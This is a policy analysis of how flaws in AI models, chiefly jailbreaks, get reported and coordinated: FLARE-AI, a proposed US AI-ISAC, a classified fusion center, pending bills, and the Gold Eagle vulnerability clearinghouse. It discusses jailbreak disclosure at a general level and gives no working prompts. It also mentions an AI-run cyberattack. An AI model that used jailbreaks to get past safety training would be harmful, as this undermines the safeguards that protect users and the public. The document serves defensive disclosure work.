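FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports. The reporter creates the file and decides who receives it, and the service does not need to keep a copy. This gives attackers no central target, keeps the service's costs low, and means reporters don't have to trust a new organization with their findings.

The drawback is that nobody at FLARE-AI is responsible for a report after it is sent. No one reruns the jailbreak to see whether it works. If 20 people report the same jailbreak in slightly different words, each developer receives 20 reports. Security researchers had suggested software that recognizes similar reports, but FLARE-AI keeps no past reports to compare new ones with.

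This could make the routing a burden for the people it is supposed to help. If each of the 200 reports from DEF CON had gone to 12 organizations, they would have required 2,400 reviews, mostly of reports that weren't ready. Software companies already have this problem. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, split its bounty program into public and private parts after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). FLARE-AI pays no bounties, which removes one motive for sending weak reports, but an AI agent can fill in six fields in seconds. Rumman Chowdhury, who has sat on the board of AVID's parent organization, also raised concerns about floods of minor reports and said that a reporting scheme needs credible, authoritative organizations behind it (Knight, 2026, *You Can Now Sound the Alarm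 on AI Behaving Badly*).

FLARE-AI also has no one to negotiate a common embargo date if one developer needs a week and another needs two months. Reporters state on the form whether and when they plan to publish, and the recipients see this plan. In the sample report, the reporter plans to publish within 30 days, which is shorter than CERT/CC's default of 45.

The routing itself could break the embargo, because developers, coordinators and public databases can all appear among the preselected recipients. Longpre and colleagues say that databases should receive only public information while developers get the technical details. That helps, but a public entry that names the affected models and the general technique may be enough for a skilled attacker. The form would be safer if it left public databases unselected whenever the reporter describes an unfixed vulnerability.

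Not every flaw needs this caution. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, an independent organization that tests AI systems, gives developers advance notice of serious security vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request. It puts most other problems with a model's behavior in a separate category. FLARE-AI accepts both kinds of flaw through the same form and leaves the decision about secrecy to the reporter, who may never have reported a flaw before.

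A developer that ignores a report faces no consequences from FLARE-AI. CERT/CC sends reminders and sets a publication date, whereas FLARE-AI's routing ends with delivery. The paper's appendix describes a way for recipients to send status updates to reporters and coordinators, and for organizations to retrieve reports later. Both would require somebody to store at least some of the information, which is hard to reconcile with the promise to keep nothing.

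FLARE-AI's designers can reasonably answer that they meant to connect the existing coordinators, not replace them. Once a report arrives, CERT/CC can validate it, manage the embargo and send reminders. According to Carnegie Mellon University, experts from CERT/CC and its AI incident team review each report that FLARE-AI sends them and arrange disclosure with the affected companies if they think it is warranted. FLARE-AI is much more convincing with CERT/CC's support than on its own. But easier reporting means more reports, and FLARE-AI doesn't provide CERT/CC with more analysts to review them.

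### Evidence and adoption so far

The evidence that FLARE-AI works is still thin. During the consultation, security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to improvements. These sessions tested whether people could complete the form. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether FLARE-AI leads more people to report flaws, helps recipients process reports more efficiently, and improves coordination.

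When the website launched on July 1, 2026, it was a working demonstration. Zhu and colleagues wrote that it delivered reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. For everyone else, it produced a file and a list of suggested recipients, and the reporter had to send the file. That month, the university announced a connection to CERT/CC's VINCE platform, the most important connection made public so far. There appear to be no published figures for how many reports people have filed, and no known case of a developer fixing a model because of one.

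In June 2026, three members of the U.S. House introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology run a voluntary program for reporting AI flaws. A revised text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333*, would have the institute consult CISA and also covers the collection and tracking of flaws. Knight reports that members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the bill and that it would create a central government database.

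The staff of such a database could recognize duplicates and follow a flaw over time, which would make up for much of what FLARE-AI lacks. But the database would also be a target for attackers, a risk FLARE-AI avoids by storing nothing. Because the program would be voluntary, a developer could still decline to take part.

### The six-developer case with FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is a good place for the university researcher whose jailbreak works on six developers' models to report it. The jailbreak has harmed nobody yet but could help someone with bad intentions, so the first step would classify it as a vulnerability. The researcher would select all six models and give each one's version and how they accessed it. The optional field for statistical evidence is the right place to record that the jailbreak works almost every time on some models and once in twenty tries on others. Attaching the complete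 log of attempts, as at DEF CON, would also help, so that a developer who sees two refusals doesn't conclude that its model is safe.

In the last step, the researcher should deselect AVID and any other public database until the embargo ends. CERT/CC should stay on the list because it is the only recipient with both a duty to coordinate and a working connection to the form. Sending the report to the six developers at the same time would let them start work sooner, but it could also lead to six separate conversations about dates. To prevent this, the researcher should state in each copy that CERT/CC has the case and give the same proposed publication date. Some of the six probably don't receive reports from FLARE-AI yet, so the researcher would have to email them the file, but would only have to fill in another form if a developer insisted on its own.

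The seventh developer would get no automatic notice, because the researcher has not tested its model and so would not tag it. According to the paper's appendix, flaws affecting many systems should trigger CERT/CC's multi-vendor procedure. A CERT/CC analyst could then decide to contact the seventh company, as with cases that arrive by other routes.

Better routing can't solve one problem with the open-weight model. Its developer might reply that it never promised protection against jailbreaks in the model card, and under the 2024 proposal this could mean that there is no flaw to report. The researcher could argue that the "common use" clause applies because so many people use the model in public chatbots, but there is no independent panel to hear the appeal. Hugging Face may be more helpful. If it hosts the model, it could put a warning on the download page once the embargo ends, where businesses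 choosing a model would see it. Businesses that had already downloaded the model would see the warning only if they returned to the page.

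## The planned US AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center

FLARE-AI can deliver a flaw report to several companies, but it has no staff to follow up. In July 2025, President Trump's administration announced a plan for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), modeled on the centers that banks and hospitals already use. The center might have both staff and a standing membership, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to exist. The government has published no opening date, membership rules or budget, and officials have not publicly settled whether the center would handle flaws in AI models at all.

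### The proposal in the AI Action Plan

The whole proposal is one sentence in the administration's AI strategy of July 23, 2025, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is to lead the center with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced models, and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The center is meant to help US critical infrastructure sectors exchange "AI-security threat information and intelligence".

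Critical infrastructure includes services such as banking, electricity, water and hospitals, so the center would mainly serve companies that use AI or that attackers might target with AI. AI developers are not a separate critical infrastructure sector, although DHS could count them as part of the information technology sector. The sentence does not specify whether developers could join, who would pay, or whether the government or the members would run the center day to day.

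Two neighboring recommendations deal with flaws more directly. DHS is to publish guidance for companies on fixing AI-specific vulnerabilities, and federal agencies are to share the AI vulnerabilities they know about with the private sector through existing software vulnerability channels. A jailbreak discovered by a federal laboratory would therefore go through those channels and not necessarily through the AI-ISAC. Both recommendations cover only information leaving the government, so neither gives university researchers a way to report a flaw to it.

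### What counts as an AI-security threat

The phrase "AI-security threat information" could cover any of these:

- attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with the data from which a power company's forecasting model learns
- attacks that criminals carry out with AI, such as phishing emails written by a chatbot
- flaws in the models themselves, such as a jailbreak that works on six companies' chatbots

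The plan's introduction to this passage discusses AI as a tool for both attackers and defenders, then warns that AI systems in critical infrastructure can themselves be attacked. It does not mention jailbreaks. Outside readers have described the center's scope differently. R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* describes its subject as AI-related cyber threats, which could mean almost anything on the list. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, the center could help federal agencies warn businesses about phishing, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models.

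A center that covered only attacks would have little reason to contact developers. A bank, for example, can block the emails in a new phishing campaign without knowing which company's model wrote them. But only the developer can change a hosted model, so a report of a jailbreak has to reach the developer to have its full effect. The center would send reports of flaws to developers only if DHS counted flaws in models as threat information and admitted developers as members, or at least agreed to notify them.

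DHS may have good reasons to prioritize attacks. Kertai and Castro (2026), in *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, argue that the United States has concentrated on securing AI systems and now urgently needs to defend existing computer networks against AI-powered attacks. An AI-ISAC that followed this advice could help a water company defend its network without doing anything about jailbreaks.

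### Progress up to December 2026

The fullest public update came on February 3, 2026, from Nick Andersen, the head of cybersecurity at CISA, which is part of DHS. He told reporters at an industry event in Washington that he knew of no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* quotes him as saying that a "pre-decisional memo" was moving through the government with a couple of options still open. More than six months after the Action Plan, officials were still choosing a basic design, including how to divide leadership between government and industry.

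In March, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, still described the AI-ISAC as something the plan called for (CNAS, 2026). In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds in software. According to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), Gold Eagle brings together AI developers and providers of essential services, two groups that would also be desirable members of an AI-ISAC.

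On October 4, Trump announced a task force on AI's security risks, the "Super Intelligence Force". On November 12, the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relayed a Reuters story. An AI-ISAC could have collected those reports, so the discussion is some evidence that no such channel was working yet.

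The administration appears to have announced no decision on the memo since February. It may have approved the memo privately, dropped it, or decided that Gold Eagle and the task force do enough of the same work.

### The private group that used the name first

By 2024 a private organization was already calling itself the AI-ISAC. Its executive director, Sidney Pearl, described it in an interview on the Redefining CyberSecurity podcast, *How the Newly-Formed AI-ISAC is Protecting Businesses from Emerging Cybersecurity Threats*. The organization belonged to an association of information sharing groups at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Its analysts used AI tools to help gather threat information, then checked it and sent members daily or weekly reports.

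Pearl wanted the group to serve the existing ISACs as well as its own members, since an organization built around one sector would struggle to cover a subject as broad as AI. He called the group neutral, positioned between technology companies that promote AI and people who fear criminal uses of it. Most of his examples concerned criminals who use AI, and he mentioned no procedure for telling a developer about a flaw in its model. The group's main customers were government bodies and companies, but individuals could volunteer.

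The fate of Pearl's group is unclear. When the Action Plan came out, Cybersecurity Dive reported that the federal center would be the first ISAC not tied to a specific sector, and it said much the same in February 2026. Its reporters either did not know of Pearl's group or did not count it, so the group had probably not become a major channel for sharing information.

### A new center or the existing ones

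Supporters of a new center point out that AI is used in every sector. A flaw in a popular model can affect a hospital and a power company in the same week, and without the center each would hear about it from a different ISAC, if at all. Understanding the flaw also takes technical expertise in advanced AI, which according to CNAS (2025) remains concentrated in a handful of companies while the government tries to catch up. CNAS's 2026 analysis gives the example of a cyberattack in which humans acted only as supervisors. Anthropic detected it through its own monitoring, so nobody else could have warned the potential victims at that stage.

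Timing is another reason. Shaun Ee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), welcomed the proposal because software companies had spent years putting features ahead of security, and AI companies could still avoid the same mistake.

The best-developed objection comes from IT-ISAC, the ISAC for the information technology industry. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, its response to the Action Plan, argues that AI is one of many tools that attackers use. There is no separate ISAC for phishing or custom malware, because defenders need to see all the threats together to decide which to deal with first. IT-ISAC already has forums on AI threats and exchanges information with the other centers through a national council. In IT-ISAC's view, nothing prevents the government from sharing any intelligence it has about such threats today, and a new organization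 would take time and money to duplicate existing work.

The IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new center would compete with it for members and attention. Its argument is still strong for attacks that criminals carry out with AI. A hospital has to stop a fraudulent email whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, and its own ISAC knows best which systems the email could put at risk. The argument also has support from a federal playbook, published in January 2025, for sharing AI security information voluntarily among agencies, companies and foreign partners (CISA, 2025). This sharing doesn't require a new institution.

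The argument is much weaker for flaws in models. No manufacturer can fix phishing, but a jailbreak affects particular products, and a few companies can do something about each of them. A hospital ISAC that learns of a jailbreak can warn hospitals, but it has no special connection to the developers and probably no one who can test six models. The IT-ISAC could recruit the developers and hire testers itself, which might well be quicker than founding a new center. However, its response discusses threats from AI and offers no procedure for flaws in AI.

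Andersen shared some of the worry about duplication. CyberScoop's *What's next for DHS's forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel* reports that he did not want the industry to feel a need to build "a separate, parallel group" later, and that he hoped to avoid a government body that ran alongside the industry's efforts without coordinating with them. Delay makes both harder to avoid, because companies that need to exchange flaws now will not wait for a memo before they start.

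### The proposal for a classified fusion center

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for a different institution, an AI Threat Fusion Center, where frontier AI companies and intelligence agencies would exchange classified information. Hersman, who once directed the US Defense Department agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, wrote the proposal after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on June 12, 2026. Anthropic disputed the decision and described the trigger as a narrow jailbreak. In Hersman's view, the government and Anthropic had no shared set of facts and improvised the rules.

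Her center would first address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, beginning with biology. Companies know what people ask their models, while intelligence agencies know which states and groups are trying to build weapons. If several accounts ask a chatbot scattered questions about growing a pathogen, for example, the developer may be unable to tell whether they belong to students or a weapons program. An analyst with access to classified intelligence might recognize the pattern and could warn other developers to look for it.

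Companies would share suspicious patterns of behavior, dangerous prompts and answers, and findings about what their models can do, but no identifiable user logs or trade secrets. In return, they would receive intelligence and classified tests of their models. Hersman wants firewalls to stop regulators and the police from using the information to punish companies, and a governing body with seats for both sides. The two sides would also share staff and costs.

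This would not replace an AI-ISAC. Hersman sees the ISACs as responsible for cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities, and argues that they lack the secure computers, cleared staff and legal authority to handle classified threats. Export controls are another reason for a formal body. A company might break the law by sending a rival the details of a jailbreak that reveals weapons information, so it is safer not to share them unless someone has defined who may receive them.

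Classification would limit sharing to very few participants. Security clearances are slow to obtain, and Hersman expects them to go only to US citizens, which excludes many engineers at AI companies and most outside researchers. She proposes using a "tear line", a less secret version of a document that omits the sources. An engineer could then receive a prompt and fix the model without learning how the government obtained the prompt. But if a student found a general-purpose jailbreak at home, classifying it would mostly cause delay, because the student would already know how it works.

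Trust is a harder problem, and it affects the AI-ISAC as well. A developer that reports a serious jailbreak to a DHS-led center is reporting it to the same government that took Anthropic's models off the market over a jailbreak. A law limiting how the government can use these reports would reassure companies more than a promise in a membership agreement. But no administration is likely to accept a law that stops it from acting on a real emergency it learned about through the center.

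Hersman hoped to use a June 5 presidential memorandum that gave agencies 120 days to build security partnerships with AI companies. That period, counted from the memorandum's date, ended on October 3, and no fusion center appears to have opened.

### Other blueprints and the bills in Congress

Several think tanks have published related designs, mostly for institutions with wider duties. In *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the Federation of American Scientists proposes an enlarged CAISI that would assess models independently and coordinate the response to emergencies. It recommends starting early on highly secure computing facilities because they take a long time to build. RAND outlines four ways to improve AI security, one of which combines self-regulation by developers with more intelligence sharing by the government. According to Hersman, IAPS has proposed a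 single federal point for collecting information on AI risks and a reserve corps of experts the government could call up in a crisis. There appears to be no equally detailed public plan for the AI-ISAC itself.

Congress has not filled the gap either. In June 2026 a bipartisan group of House members introduced a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would give CAISI a legal basis and $300 million over three years, and renew the 2015 law that protects companies when they share threat information. Cybersecurity Dive's account of the draft does not mention an AI-ISAC. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) covers a narrower House bill, introduced on July 23 with co-sponsors from both parties, on how antitrust law applies when companies share information about the risks of frontier models. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI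 Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support such legislation so that fear of antitrust law does not deter legitimate cooperation. Such a law could help an AI-ISAC recruit developers, but it would not establish the center.

The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July, is more promising for outside researchers. It defines an AI security vulnerability to include attacks that get around a model's safety or alignment mechanisms, which would settle whether a jailbreak counts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), working with CISA, would have a year to set up voluntary reporting for companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academics. Its staff would keep the affected parties confidential and give all reports of the same incident one identifier, a service that AVID has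 suspended and FLARE-AI does not offer.

The reporting program covers incidents, not vulnerabilities. But the bill defines a security incident as an event that materially increases the risk of certain attacks or the ability to carry them out, so a researcher could argue that discovering a powerful jailbreak counts, even if nobody has misused it. It would be safer for Congress to add the word "vulnerabilities".

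The designs differ most in who could report a flaw and who would hear about it.

| Design | Who could report | Who would receive the information |
|---|---|---|
| A new AI-ISAC | Probably members and federal agencies | Members, mainly in critical infrastructure |
| Existing ISACs, as the IT-ISAC prefers | Members of each ISAC and the government | Members, and other ISACs through the national council |
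| Hersman's fusion center | Frontier AI companies and intelligence agencies | Participants with clearances; others through tear lines |
| Warner's reporting program | Companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academics | NIST, in coordination with CISA |

### What an ISAC would do with a model flaw

In a typical ISAC, a member that notices an attack reports it to the center's analysts, who check the report, remove the victim's name if necessary and send it to the other members. Many ISACs label each message using the Traffic Light Protocol, a common set of rules on how widely recipients may share information. Red restricts the information to the people in the exchange. Amber lets recipients share it with colleagues and clients who need to know, green lets them share it with the wider community, and clear puts no limit on sharing.

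These confidentiality rules make members willing to share, and they work well when it is the members who have to act. Suppose a bank finds a jailbreak in a chatbot that it licenses and sends it to an AI-ISAC marked amber. Other banks can immediately restrict what their own chatbots may do. But only the chatbot's developer can change the model, and the developer is the banks' supplier, not their client. If it is not a member, the other banks may not warn it without permission. The bank that found the jailbreak could contact the developer itself, but membership alone would not require it to, so the developer might not learn of the flaw.

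Admitting developers would solve this but bring back the problem of rivalry. The center could run one group where developers exchange jailbreak prompts and a larger one where infrastructure companies receive a description of them and advice on protection. Small and foreign developers would need a way to join the first group, or jailbreaks that the leading companies had dealt with would keep working on other developers' models.

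An outside researcher would have even less of a role. A center could accept reports from nonmembers, but the researcher would not normally see the discussion that followed or have any say in when it ended. An ISAC has no equivalent of CERT/CC's 45-day deadline, so members can keep a warning to themselves indefinitely. An AI-ISAC would probably provide three of the five functions of a shared body (intake, routing and some validation), but not a managed embargo or a public record.

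### Whether CISA could run the center

DHS would presumably give much of the work to CISA, which was short of staff in February, when Andersen said it was working with the department to fill its ranks. How much the shortage matters depends on how the government designs the center. If companies ran it and paid its analysts, CISA would mainly supply intelligence and a few liaison officers. If CISA ran it, the same small staff would have to recruit members, check reports and answer questions at all hours.

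Checking model flaws would take much of that time. A jailbreak that works once in twenty tries would need 59 attempts per model, or 354 for six models. Software can run the attempts, but specialists still have to decide whether the answers are harmful. CAISI may be better placed than DHS to provide those specialists. According to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*, CAISI has assembled scientists with expertise in both machine learning and cybersecurity and already works directly with two leading developers. Under the Action Plan, though, DHS is in charge of the AI-ISAC and CAISI is a partner.

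DHS also has to regain the trust of the companies it would invite. In 2025 it disbanded the council it had used to work with operators of critical infrastructure. CyberScoop reports that the operators felt blindsided and that many lost access to federal threat intelligence. The department's new secretary, Markwayne Mullin, reportedly wants to repair the relationship, partly through a replacement program called ANCHOR-CI. Operators that lost access without warning may still hesitate to share their weaknesses with a new federal center.

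CISA's position within the government looks weak too. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) points out that the agency has no visible role in the task force announced in October, even though the task force is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure. CISA could still open an AI-ISAC, but a company deciding whom to call about a dangerous jailbreak will probably choose the office that has the president's attention. If that is the task force, CISA would struggle to make its center the usual place to report.

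### The six-developer case with an AI-ISAC

The university researcher whose jailbreak works on six developers' models cannot report it to the federal AI-ISAC because the center has not opened yet. Waiting would leave the models exposed, so CERT/CC remains the better choice, and FLARE-AI is a convenient way to reach it.

Suppose the center opened and four of the six developers joined, along with a few hundred banks, hospitals and energy companies. The researcher would not be a member, but CERT/CC could pass a warning to the center while handling the case. CERT/CC would still have to notify the other two developers directly. Members that run the open-weight model would benefit most, since they could add a filter weeks before publication. Most other people who have downloaded the model would still receive no warning.

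An AI-ISAC could do more than existing bodies for the seventh developer, whose model the researcher never tested. CERT/CC has to suspect that a company has the flaw before contacting it. An ISAC sends a warning to every member it might concern, so the seventh developer, if it were a member, would routinely receive the warning and could then run the prompt on its own model.

That requires giving the seventh developer the working prompt, but a hospital needs only a description of the attack and advice on what to restrict. CERT/CC should therefore send the center two versions, both with the publication date, and include the prompt only in the one for developers. The researcher should agree only if they remain free to publish on that date, even if some members want the jailbreak kept confidential for longer.

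## Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds in software

The Trump administration opened Gold Eagle six weeks after ordering it, while the AI-ISAC was still waiting for a decision. Gold Eagle is a federal clearinghouse for software flaws that people find with the help of AI. A report of a mistake that an AI model finds in a web server's code belongs there, but a report of a prompt that defeats a model's safety training probably doesn't. Gold Eagle is still relevant to model flaws, because a clearinghouse for them would also have to recognize duplicate reports and warn many companies at once.

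### Whether Gold Eagle accepts model flaws

President Trump ordered the clearinghouse in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the clearinghouse to coordinate scanning for "software vulnerabilities", find and validate them, and coordinate the fixes and the distribution of patches. The order is written for flaws that someone can patch, which is rarely possible with a jailbreak, though a lawyer could argue that a language model is software and a jailbreak is one of its vulnerabilities.

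CISA's guidance from August is more ambiguous. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, quotes it as describing a tool for "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting". That phrase concerns how a flaw is found, so on its own it could cover a jailbreak discovered by an automated tool. CISA tells people to keep using VINCE, CERT/CC's platform, for "traditional vulnerability disclosure", which would include a jailbreak that a person found by hand. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the clearinghouse's subject more broadly, as "AI-related vulnerabilities and threats", but it is a summary for Congress and doesn't change the order.

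A jailbreak report sent to Gold Eagle might still reach the right people, because reports that pass its first check become cases in VINCE, where CERT/CC already handles jailbreaks. No published rule guarantees this. Gold Eagle is much better suited to flaws in the software around a model. For example, if an AI tool had found the Keras flaw that CERT/CC described in 2024, Gold Eagle would have been a natural place to report it.

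### From the order to the launch

Trump gave the Treasury secretary 30 days, until July 2, to form the clearinghouse. The White House announced it on July 14, 12 days late but still quick for a project involving several departments. The White House (2026) credits the government's "existing authorities and resources". One of these was VINCE, which CERT/CC had been using for years.

Treasury leads the clearinghouse. The order directs it to consult the national cyber director, who advises the president on cybersecurity, the Department of Homeland Security through CISA, and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) through the National Security Agency (NSA). CISA contributes its disclosure program, which runs on VINCE. The NSA defends military networks and spies on foreign ones, and the order doesn't specify which NSA staff would take part.

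Treasury is an unusual choice, since CISA was set up for this kind of work. One reason, according to Cybersecurity Dive, is that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not specified at the launch who would manage daily operations. A month after the launch, CISA wrote that it was helping to run the clearinghouse.

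### How a report moves through Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle's first task would be to prevent some duplicate scanning. Suppose three banks use AI models to scan the same open-source library, a free component that many companies build into their products, and all find the same error. If they had told the clearinghouse what they planned to scan, two of them could have scanned other software instead.

If all three scan the library anyway, they each send in a report. At the launch, officials presented VINCE as the place to submit it. Anyone can submit a report there, and can do so anonymously, according to the law firm Steptoe. By August, CISA was describing Gold Eagle as an additional channel for reports made with AI. A researcher who used AI for only part of the work might not know which channel to use.

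Gold Eagle's software then looks for duplicates and merges the three reports into one. This matters most for open-source developers, many of them volunteers, who say that AI-generated reports have overwhelmed them. CISA has not explained publicly how the software identifies reports of the same flaw.

Next, someone has to check that the error is real and that an attacker could use it. In The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, a senior official describes a team of government and industry engineers who sort, rank and fix flaws. Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, told Cybersecurity Dive that automation and AI would analyze and rank the reports before they reached CERT/CC.

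The ranking determines which flaws get attention first. In late July, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) found no guidance on how the clearinghouse would set its priorities. Nick Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization" at a security conference in August. Katie Moussouris, who coauthored the international standards on disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, doubts that one ranking can suit every organization. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she argues that at least two of the four criteria in CISA's directive on how to rank updates depend on the organization applying them. An error in the library might be urgent for a hospital that uses it to open files from strangers, but trivial for a bank that uses it only on its own documents.

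Finally, according to Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, a report that qualifies for coordinated disclosure becomes a case in VINCE, and CERT/CC then follows its usual procedure. Gold Eagle cannot order the library's developers to fix the error, but it aims to help distribute the patch and warn operators of critical infrastructure. In July, its administrators were still building a way to send those warnings without leaks.

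Gold Eagle therefore handles intake, validation and part of the routing, and depends on CERT/CC for the embargo and the public record. It could save CERT/CC's analysts a lot of sorting, but they still have to manage the cases it sends them.

### What it had done by December 2026

The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in and ranking vulnerabilities. As of early December, there appear to be no published figures for how many reports it has received, how many duplicates it has removed or how many flaws have been fixed as a result.

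The list of participants is missing too. In late July, Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse* described the private companies involved as still unknown, although Anthropic had said it would take part.

It makes sense to keep individual flaws secret until they are fixed, but publishing totals would not help attackers. Private projects have published such totals. Red Hat, an IBM subsidiary that makes open-source software for businesses, runs a commercial clearinghouse called Lightwell, which had fixed 400 open-source vulnerabilities by early October, according to *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026).

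VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analyzes Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and partner companies use AI to look for flaws in software. By November, Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings and marked 217 (0.6%) as fixed. Since September, it had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. VulnCheck has some commercial interest in the comparison, and Anthropic may be slow to record fixes, since Moussouris noticed in the summer that its public dashboard was out of date. But even ten times as many fixes would be less than 6% of the findings.

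If Gold Eagle has the same problem, a large number of reports would be poor evidence of success. A better measure would be how many flaws vendors fixed and how long they took, compared with similar flaws that never went through the clearinghouse. For this reason, Moussouris asked the government in the summer to record a baseline.

### Claims of speed and the experts' doubts

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told reporters at the launch that Gold Eagle "by concept and design" allows coordination "at a speed and scale never seen before". The clearinghouse had only just started work, so he was describing what its designers intended.

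A month later, most of the experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive were skeptical of Gold Eagle. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the software company Corridor, saw no need for it because he thought companies were already doing the job well. He wanted the government to restore the staff and partnerships that CISA had lost under Trump. Noah Ringler, who used to lead AI policy at the Department of Homeland Security, would also have preferred more funding for existing channels. Existing channels included Lightwell, Akrites from the Linux Foundation, and Athena from the security company Chainguard, which had all started within a few weeks of one another.

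Moussouris was more hopeful, but she expected Gold Eagle to do less than its creators promised. It can coordinate scanning only among its participants, while researchers elsewhere will scan whatever they like and report flaws directly to the developers. She thought federal agencies might at least stop duplicating each other's scans. She also argued that researchers and vendors have trusted CERT/CC for decades, whereas Treasury has neither those relationships nor experience coordinating disclosure.

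Her most serious concern was that CERT/CC does not have enough analysts for a program of this size. Without more money, she said, reports could wait for weeks or months. The Congressional Research Service found that Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its fiscal year 2027 budget. Ruggiero responds that software will do the first sorting. This should help with duplicates and obvious mistakes, but an analyst still has to persuade a reluctant vendor to act.

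The experts disagreed about how useful validation still is. Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, thought the worry about worthless AI reports was a bit outdated, because companies had become much better at recognizing real flaws. VulnCheck's analysis suggests otherwise, since the developers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, refused to accept 19 of Anthropic's 34 published reports as vulnerabilities. A clearinghouse that filtered out such reports first would save volunteers a lot of work.

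In response to the charge of duplication, CISA says that Gold Eagle supplements private efforts and that VINCE alone can't handle the volume of AI reports. Lorenc, whose own project overlaps with Gold Eagle, hoped the two projects could work together and saw an important role for the government in telling people what to do about a flaw. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Bob Costello, formerly CISA's chief information officer, says he expects towns and other small operators that can't find these flaws themselves to benefit most. Lightwell serves paying customers, so a free public service could well reach organizations that Lightwell doesn't.

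CISA's reply doesn't address the danger of keeping so many unfixed flaws together. Moussouris called the store a "bug jackpot" for hackers, who could break into one database instead of a thousand companies. In November, intruders got into some systems at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a Treasury bureau, according to *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026). No one has reported a connection to Gold Eagle, and Carnegie Mellon, not Treasury, runs VINCE. Still, the breach will not reassure companies deciding whether to send their worst flaws to a program Treasury leads.

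### Who decides when a vendor is told

A software flaw is valuable to spies when the vendor doesn't know about it, because no patch exists. The NSA uses such flaws to get into foreign computers, and the Department of War also conducts cyberattacks. Both have a role in Gold Eagle, so they would have a reason to delay some of the warnings that the clearinghouse exists to send.

The US government already has a procedure for this conflict, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a charter that the first Trump administration published in 2017, officials from agencies including the NSA, the CIA, Treasury and Homeland Security decide whether to tell a vendor about a newly discovered flaw or keep it secret for intelligence, military or police use.

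It is unclear whether this procedure covers flaws that arrive through Gold Eagle. *When AI Finds a Software Flaw* (Schlangen, 2026) found no rule on who may delay a warning in either the order or CISA's fact sheet. The answer may depend on where a flaw came from. If NSA staff discover one while scanning for the clearinghouse, the government has found it, and the 2017 procedure seems to apply. But a bank that submits a flaw to get it fixed expects the vendor to hear about it, and would feel deceived if an agency used it first. Schlangen's harder example is a flaw in a common network device that a company submits to the clearinghouse on the same day that an independent researcher reports it.

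Schlangen wants Congress to require a record of where each flaw came from and to make immediate notification the default. An agency that wanted a delay would have to refer the case to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. This is a good rule for Gold Eagle, but the hardest cases would go to a process that Willcockson, in *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, considers too opaque. Willcockson wants laws requiring that process to favor disclosure too. Publishing the number of delays each year would also help, since a company could then judge how often its reports might be delayed.

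There is no public evidence that any agency has held back a warning from Gold Eagle. Doing so would be risky, since federal offices often use the same software and another researcher might publish the flaw. The problem is older than the clearinghouse, because CERT/CC's policy already lets it share unfixed flaws with its government sponsors. But unlike CERT/CC, which has a 45-day embargo, Gold Eagle has no published deadline for opening a case after it receives a report.

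Executive Order 14409 may also help agencies find flaws before anyone else. It invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Agencies could use that time to scan software with a model that neither the vendors nor outside researchers have. A rule covering only the reports companies submit would not apply to flaws the agencies found this way.

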